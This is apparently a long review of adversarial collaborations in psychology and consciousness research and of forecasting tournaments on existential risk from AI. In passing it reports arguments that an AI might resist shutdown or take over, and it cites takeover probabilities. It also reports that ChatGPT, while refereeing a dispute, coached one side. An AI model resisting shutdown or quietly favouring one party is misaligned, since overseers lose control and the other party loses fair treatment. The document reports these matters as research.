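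A dispute about money and happiness had a similar solution. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no survey questions, such as whether people had felt a lot of worry or enjoyment the day before. Killingsworth used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who rated how they felt on a scale from "very bad" to "very good" when prompted by phone at random moments.

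In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and their facilitator, Mellers, accepted both results as valid and asked how both could be true. They guessed that the leveling off applied only to an unhappy minority. To check this, they used Killingsworth's data to compare the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income below and above $100,000, which is close to the original threshold after inflation. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which is not distinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people it became steeper, which nobody had expected.

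They also explained what each side had got wrong. Most happy people had nearly perfect scores on Kahneman and Deaton's questions, so the questions could detect differences only among unhappy people. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the flattening among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest.

This is the clearest case of rivals agreeing on an answer, but the evidence for it is weaker than their agreement suggests. The two rivals collected no new data, and one of them, Killingsworth, did the analysis. They attributed the close match between the two studies partly to luck. The effects are also small. Median happiness at $15,000 and at $250,000 differs by about five points on a 100-point scale. Deaton did not take part, and they warn readers not to assume that he endorses the paper.

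### Testing broad theories

Latham and Erez, like Killingsworth and Kahneman, were trying to explain two sets of findings. A clear answer is harder to get when the rivals hold general theories.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, whether both sides are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are the most rigid. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and removed any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

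They tested this in two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans. People rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each statement, and rated it again. The statements came in pairs that favored opposite sides. For example, one said the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart said state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator from none of the three camps analyzed the data.

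In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

The whole team accepted these numbers but did not agree on how to interpret them. Some could say that conservatives were slightly more rigid in both studies, as one theory predicted. Others could say that a one-point difference on a scale from −100 to 100 is practically nothing, as the rival theory predicted. The team had chosen not to set a minimum effect size in advance, partly because earlier research gave no clear benchmark for this measure. That was a reasonable explanation, but the decision left out the most useful part of the 2001 protocol.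 If the team had agreed beforehand on a minimum of two points, for example, the result would have counted against those who expected conservatives to be more rigid.

A much larger project on consciousness did set criteria in advance. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is the capacity of a network to influence itself, and its supporters locate it mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and it gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate consortium, agreed on predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. They published the plan in 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik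 and colleagues).

Neutral teams then collected and analyzed the data (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, for 34 people, electrodes inside the skull.

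The results matched some of each theory's predictions. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, which fits integrated information theory, but the sustained synchronization the theory predicted there did not appear. Frontal and visual areas did synchronize, as workspace theory predicted. But the theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, and this was generally absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features of the images, such as which way a face was turned.

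The dispute continued. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The paper argues that these supporters can't blame the missing burst on insensitive equipment, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the images appeared. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that either camp could change its account of where consciousness arises in the brain while keeping the mathematical or computational core of its theory. The tests addressed only the location, because the core is hard to test directly. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (February 2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues set out a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. Their co-authors include Giulio Tononi, who originated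 integrated information theory, so at least some of the people involved still think the method is worth using.

### Help from language models

Part of the work in these projects is establishing what the two sides disagree about. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported using large language models to do this. Two groups of researchers disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and in particular about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the display is also a minority in their own community.

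The team used the models to extract each side's claims, organize them, identify the central disagreements and draft possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and overestimated it more when the same group was a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

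The AI may have contributed little to that convergence, because the experiments gave a fairly clear answer that might have persuaded the camps anyway. The team acknowledges that it did not compare the project with one run without AI. It suggests, more modestly, that AI can make such projects easier to start and seem fairer to both sides.

In Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains that these projects are rare and usually end in a call for more research. He wants AI to declare a winner, arguing that it has no stake in who wins. He asked ChatGPT to referee his own argument with the biostatistician Erik van Zwet, and it scored the dispute 5–4 in Schimmack's favor. But it also helped Schimmack with his side of the dispute, advising him not to reply again and to bring any new simulations by van Zwet "here first." An AI arbiter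 would be more credible if both rivals wrote its instructions together before it read their arguments.

### Do the rivals change their minds?

Of these projects, only the minority-salience project has a published summary that reports how the rivals' confidence changed. For the others, the evidence is mostly what the rivals were willing to write, which could differ from what they believed. A scientist may concede a point in print to get a joint paper finished, or lose confidence in a theory without saying so.

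Going by what they wrote, the rival scientists mostly narrowed their claims. Hertwig came to treat ambiguous wording as one of several causes of the error, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people don't rely on stereotypes. Kahneman later restricted his claim about income to the least happy fifth of people. Bowes and colleagues wrote that researchers, "including us," may need to update their beliefs, and recommended asking when ideology predicts rigidity instead of who is more rigid. None of these people simply adopted the other side's theory.

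Narrowing a claim can correct it. Before the collaboration, a reader of Kahneman and Deaton could have concluded that earning more than $75,000 makes no difference to anyone's happiness, and afterward Kahneman himself said this was wrong. But narrowing can also protect a theory. If supporters of workspace theory stop predicting the burst that failed to appear, and make no new prediction that could fail, they only make the theory harder to test.

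The kind of question seems to matter, as it did for Team B's technical panels. Latham and Erez could each be right about their own experiments, so neither had to give up much to explain the conflict. A theorist of consciousness may have to give up more, and can more easily blame a bad result on the choice of measurement. With so few cases, though, the difference could also come from the personalities involved.

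### Outside readers

An adversarial collaboration may help people outside the dispute more than those in it. If a skeptic and a believer both approved the method, readers have less reason to worry that one side picked a test it knew it would win. None of these projects shows how far readers changed their minds, but the reception of one study of racial bias gives some idea.

Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, asked whether tests of automatic bias predict discrimination. The best-known of these, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly people pair Black or White faces with positive and negative words. The team included supporters of such tests, skeptics and neutral researchers. They gave 2,114 White Americans four of the tests, five questionnaires about racial attitudes, and four tasks in which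 they could discriminate, such as choosing between job applicants. The questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in behavior, and the tests explained about 2.5% beyond that. The team wrote that the results could be read optimistically or pessimistically.

Two outside experts read the study differently, and neither reported changing his mind. David March, a psychologist, said in Dolan's *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (2026) that the tests' contribution was "modest, but it appears to be real," and that the study confirmed that they predict behavior. Schimmack, a longtime critic of the tests, wrote in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) that the effects were as small as those found in the previous twenty years and didn't change the conclusion.

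However, both are specialists. Readers without a position to defend may be easier to persuade, like those who changed their recommendations about the imaginary school after reading the missing arguments. Researchers could test this by asking readers for their probabilities before and after they read either a joint paper or two separate papers with the same data.

### Who takes part, and what they can test

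Schimmack objected mainly that the team had left out critics like him, who specialize in whether psychological tests measure what they claim to. The team's statistical model treated automatic and conscious attitudes as distinct, with a correlation of 0.41. Schimmack pointed out that two of its four bias tests were nearly identical versions of the Implicit Association Test, and that the model assumed they had nothing in common except the bias they measured. Under a different assumption, he estimated a correlation of 0.74, with a range of 0.56 to 0.92. That does not show that the two attitudes are the same, but it greatly weakens the case for separating them. An assumption that all the members of a collaboration share can therefore survive even when they resolve their disagreements.

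Adversarial collaborations also tend to attract people who get along. Castille says that to succeed, collaborators must be willing to admit they might be wrong and must not dislike each other personally. So the most stubborn rivals are the least likely to take part. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman wanted scholars to feel obliged to accept an offer of collaboration, and editors to require one before publishing separate critiques. This would bring in more reluctant rivals, who might also be harder to work with.

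A second drawback is that a design acceptable to everyone may test only a small part of the dispute. Bowes and colleagues gave up 43 of their 44 measures, and wrote that some alternatives would almost certainly have produced different results. Schimmack complained that the tasks in the racial bias study were only loosely connected to discrimination in hospitals, workplaces or policing. Axt and colleagues partly agree, since they want the next joint study to examine organizations where people are accountable for their decisions.

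Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists who promote the method and worked on both studies, argue in reply that the shared veto stops researchers from choosing whichever method best supports their own theory. If so, joint studies should find smaller effects than the rivals' earlier papers did, and in their paper with Bowes they propose checking this. They also acknowledge that small, qualified results make the method unattractive, because scientific careers reward large and general findings. Joint studies also take a long time. Bowes and colleagues collected their main data in 2022 and published in September 2025. The consciousness project took more than two years to get from its published plan to its published results, and it needed several laboratories and three kinds of brain recording.

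Some disputes may have no decisive test. iiab.live's *Adversarial collaboration*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, summarizes Tetlock's view of where joint studies can help. He accepts that conditions are poor in a field that disagrees about methods and has split into hostile camps whose political allies treat any concession as weakness. He expects collaboration to be most useful in the "murky middle," where the conditions for testing theories are "less than ideal but not yet hopeless." This is a sensible way to choose disputes, but it excludes some of the most important ones. Rivals who disagree about the next fifty years, as in a later collaboration on AI risk, can't produce the disputed outcome in an experiment, so they have to look for earlier events on which their predictions differ.

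## Did experts and superforecasters persuade each other about existential risk?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate debated their disagreements about the next hundred years. The institute offered them money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. Hardly anyone changed their minds during the four months of debate.

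### How someone becomes a superforecaster

The name "superforecasters" comes from a contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. For four years, teams gave probabilities for political and economic events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a large group of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they identified the 2% of volunteers who were most consistently accurate, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams to improve one another's thinking. The project won easily, even against the government's own analysts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and did 60% better than the average of untrained volunteers working alone.

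Those were mostly questions that would resolve within a year or two. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The question of human extinction by 2100 will take much longer to resolve, and most people think the probability is far below that range. Neither superforecasters nor experts have a track record on questions like that.

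### Four stages

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries reverse these numbers, including one that Hadshar wrote with the Institute, but that summary's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, more than the 80 that the reversed numbers allow. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general.

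Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. Toward the end, teams wrote up their main arguments and read those of other teams.

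Mäs and Flache also had people exchange arguments with like-minded partners and then with opponents, and opinions converged in the later rounds. If people responded to arguments about extinction the same way, the third stage should have brought the two groups much closer.

The organizers spent about six months on definitions so that everyone would be arguing about the same things. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

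### Scoring a forecast about 2100

The organizers could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what happened. A common scoring rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

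This doesn't help with forecasts of extinction by 2100, because participants would wait most of a lifetime for their scores, and nobody would survive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Even if the outcome were known soon, the incentive would be weak, because someone who believed the risk was 3% but reported 0.38% would expect an extra penalty of only about 0.0007.

For later dates, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored better the closer those predictions came. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method on questions with answers they could check. People randomly assigned to predict other people's forecasts were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than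 a control group.

The method has a weakness when the arguments people have heard are mostly on one side. It rewards participants for knowing which arguments others find convincing, so a participant who discovers an important new argument has no reason to use it when predicting the answers of people who haven't heard it. The prizes for persuasive explanations gave participants a reason to share such arguments, at least with their own teams.

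### The gap on AI

The widest disagreement was over AI. These are the median forecasts that Hadshar reports.

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

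The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The groups agreed most about nuclear war. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100, almost twice their estimate for AI, and a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, a fifth of their estimate for AI. They put extinction from natural causes at 0.0043%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

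The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone can still think the problem gets too little attention. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament.

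The Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. One superforecaster who studied the published figures noticed some convergence on AI risk, although superforecasters had generally become more skeptical during the debate. The experts must therefore have lowered their estimates more than the superforecasters did. The change was small, and nobody knows yet whether it made the forecasts more accurate.

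### The arguments they exchanged

The debate failed even though neither side lacked arguments. Each team had to summarize the main points its members had raised, and Hadshar's list of these points is fairly balanced. Skeptics argued that AI might need new breakthroughs, that people had wrongly predicted powerful AI before, and that humans would fight back and would not give AI control of anything dangerous. The more worried participants replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected, that an AI might try to stop people from shutting it down, and that people would hand over control because it was efficient.

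Skeptics also emphasized how hard it would be to kill almost everyone, including people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. This is a good argument against extinction but a much weaker one against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If it were the main source of disagreement, the two groups' forecasts for catastrophe should have been nearly the same, but they still differed by a factor of between five and six, compared with about eight for extinction.

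Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive doesn't seem to explain most of the gap either. After the tournament, some participants answered a follow-up survey. The superforecasters among them had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225% in the tournament and the experts had put it at 2%, a ninefold difference. In the survey, the organizers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters raised their estimate to 1% and experts raised theirs to 6%, still a sixfold difference. The comparison is rough, because the survey questions differed slightly from the tournament's and only about 20 experts replied.

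Superforecasters were also willing to reject the result of a formal model that used their own forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had built a model of when companies would be able to afford the computing power for AI that transforms the economy. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the model gives roughly a 35% chance of such AI by 2070 when it uses superforecasters' forecasts of hardware prices, spending and efficiency. Superforecasters themselves gave it 3.75%. They may have been right to distrust the model, which has other inputs they weren't asked about. Still, an expert who persuaded them about hardware prices would not have changed their forecast of such AI much.

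### How well did the debate work?

Several participants blamed the format. One said that by the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been working on the tournament for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Another, commenting on the Institute's announcement, doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waited, often for more than a week, for feedback from teammates he or she described as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames."

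Participants also complained about quality. One saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A superforecaster thought the organizers had spread the discussion over too many questions instead of focusing on a few cruxes, the questions whose answers would change people's beliefs about the main one. Many of the other superforecasters assumed that recent AI progress was hype and wouldn't look closely enough to find out why others disagreed. But one of them became less skeptical after someone pointed them to research on how a machine could reason about cause and effect.

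One expert did recall persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they hadn't thought of. So some participants heard arguments that were new to them and sometimes changed their minds, but this happened too rarely to shift the medians much. More engagement might have helped, although a later project in which 22 people argued only about AI also ended with little agreement.

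Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the participants' failure to converge. Participants may have mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already thought instead of weighing the evidence methodically, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody could soon embarrass them by proving them wrong. In support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

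The first of those findings need not reflect a mistake, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The second is harder to excuse, because participants had a financial reason to predict other people's views correctly. It suggests that the worried participants misjudged how convincing their arguments were, perhaps because they spent their time among people who accepted those arguments.

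About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). One commenter argued that academics who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, while superforecasters take part in such exercises as a hobby. "Experts" is therefore a misleading label for the group that gave the higher estimate. Superforecasters aren't typical of good forecasters either. Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Only 13 people answered Samotsvety's question, and it differed from the one superforecasters answered, but the wording is unlikely to explain the difference between 25% and the superforecasters' 2.13%.

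### The first 38 answers

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% instead of 3%, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been talking to one another for years. They were no better than experts at predicting experts.

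The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2023 that superforecasters already seemed to be wrong about AI. They had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts had expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had apparently cost about $60 million to train.

By mid-2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither beat simply predicting no change or extending current trends, partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median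 of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending current trends.

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
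| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events are closely related, because a general speedup in AI would raise all four scores at once. If we treat them as a single event, the experts' forecasts fit the results about two and a half times better. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts would fit about 65 times better. The true figure is probably between these, and nearer the lower one.

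Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their advantage there may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology in their own fields.

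### Why accuracy doesn't settle the argument about risk

The organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero.

Superforecasters in this tournament weren't more accurate than the experts overall, and the participants who forecast best were no more skeptical than the rest. This undercuts the argument, often made by skeptics, that we should believe superforecasters about extinction because they are better forecasters. An AI expert can fairly point out that superforecasters underestimated AI more, but can't say that the most accurate participants were the most worried.

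A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that skill at short-run forecasting is irrelevant, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions. If luck accounted for 70% of the differences in measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as only about 0.16, roughly the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 150 people.

More questions will come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The forecasts of AI catastrophe will tell us almost nothing by then about which group was right, unless one happens. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that there would be no catastrophe before the end of 2030, and experts gave 99.65%, so that outcome would favor superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. A catastrophe would favor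 the experts by a factor of 35.

### Forecasts of AI since the tournament

Later comparisons show the same error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many people's forecasts with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and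 by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd chose the comparisons himself and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he is not neutral. But he reports his own misses, such as the 7% chance he gave that AI would achieve such a result in mathematics by the end of 2027. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. A skeptic could reasonably say that the lack of such effects matters more to the risk of catastrophe than test scores do. But many skeptics in the tournament had relied on the claim that AI would need new breakthroughs or was mostly hype, and that claim is now much weaker.

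In May and June 2026, the Institute asked its standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe. They gave a 2% chance by 2050 and 5% by 2100, less than half of what the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 and more than twice what superforecasters gave. The panel has different members and answered a somewhat different question, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Its answers do suggest that the tournament's 12% was high for experts, as one would expect from the way the tournament recruited them.

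### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems with ForecastBench, which uses questions from prediction markets and others generated from public data. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The comparison is indirect, because the Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from those.

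In September the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' estimates of catastrophic risk. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median estimate of four leading models, which is included in the last row of the table for comparison with the human figures.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
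| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' forecasts are very close to those of the tournament's AI experts, but they may not be independent evidence. The models have no careers to protect, don't get tired by the fortieth question, and have excellent short-run records. However, they were trained on a huge amount of human writing, which includes the public debate about AI risk and quite possibly the tournament's own results. Their agreement with the experts could come from weighing the arguments and reaching the same conclusion, or from repeating the numbers that appear most often in their training data. In the second case, treating their forecasts as new evidence would count the same people's views twice.

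The four models also provide fewer than four independent opinions, because they all come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, four models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The four models' estimates for 2050 do vary, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a spread about as wide as the gap between the superforecasters and the experts in 2022.

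Researchers could test how much the models' forecasts depend on the existing pool of material by giving the same model mostly skeptical material, then mostly worried material, then equal amounts of both. If the model could correct for a one-sided pool, its estimate would change much less than those of the students who read one side of a court case. However, a stable estimate could also reflect a fixed bias from training, which changing the material at the time of the forecast wouldn't remove.

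AI models may share human forecasters' blind spots about AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts he mentions don't find this pattern anomalous, and a single surprising speedup could produce a long run of misses. He also reports that when the Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Arguments about AI risk depend heavily on such questions, including how dangerous AI would be if it could replace human workers by 2070.

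## Why did two months of structured debate barely move estimates of AI risk?

To explain the deadlock over AI in the 2022 tournament, some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for worry, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with AI as the only subject and 22 participants, half skeptical of the risk and half concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025). After eight weeks, the median concerned participant still put the risk about 170 times as high as the median skeptic did.

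### Who took part, and what they read

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organizers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put that chance above 10%.

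Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on AI risk, also paid for this project. Its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side and suggested some of the reading. If a catastrophe happened, a panel of the foundation's researchers would decide whether AI had caused it. The foundation was well placed to find good advocates for the concerned view, but no comparable organization helped find skeptics.

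The preparation was lopsided too. The organizers asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on the dangers of AI. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe giving the concerned participants a skeptical reading list or sessions with visiting skeptics.

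Everything else was the same for both groups. They debated in an online forum, where moderators stepped in if people became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The organizers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

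The unequal preparation made sense for testing whether the skeptics simply hadn't heard the case for worry. They heard it at length from people who believed it, and most of them still put the risk far below 1%. The project was a weaker test of whether the concerned participants had heard too little from skeptics, because they met the skeptical case mainly through eleven people, most of them generalists. One skeptic, forecasting the price of computing power, admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise." The project therefore doesn't show whether a technically expert critic would have persuaded the concerned side more.

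### Small changes, often for outside reasons

The organizers asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive might not count.

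| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Nearly all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side, but the two sides' odds changed by similar proportions. The concerned median's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptical median's odds rose by about a fifth.

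Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk more strongly than they expected since GPT-4's release in March 2023. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, the largest drop in the group. Of the other three, one had come to think that an AI might take over without wiping people out, one had found that fewer species than expected died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason.

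The effects of the news and the debate are hard to separate. One of the three participants who cited policy went from 21% to 18% and wrote that regulation had not really been part of the original estimate. The skeptics had argued throughout that people would react to danger, so this participant may have learned from them an argument they had missed. No comparison group followed the news for two months without debating, so nobody can say how far the estimates would have fallen anyway.

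Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One skeptic raised an estimate from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI had growing control but not yet complete superiority. Another doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher. A third saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They concluded that the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

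Fifteen of the 22 therefore changed their estimates, not counting the typing error, but whether people updated is a poor measure if it counts a move from 0.05% to 0.07% the same as a move from 60% to 30%. By that measure, the debate looks successful compared with other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave complicated answers.

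### What would change one person's mind

The project also aimed to find events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour each on four more, one of which ran until 2070. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

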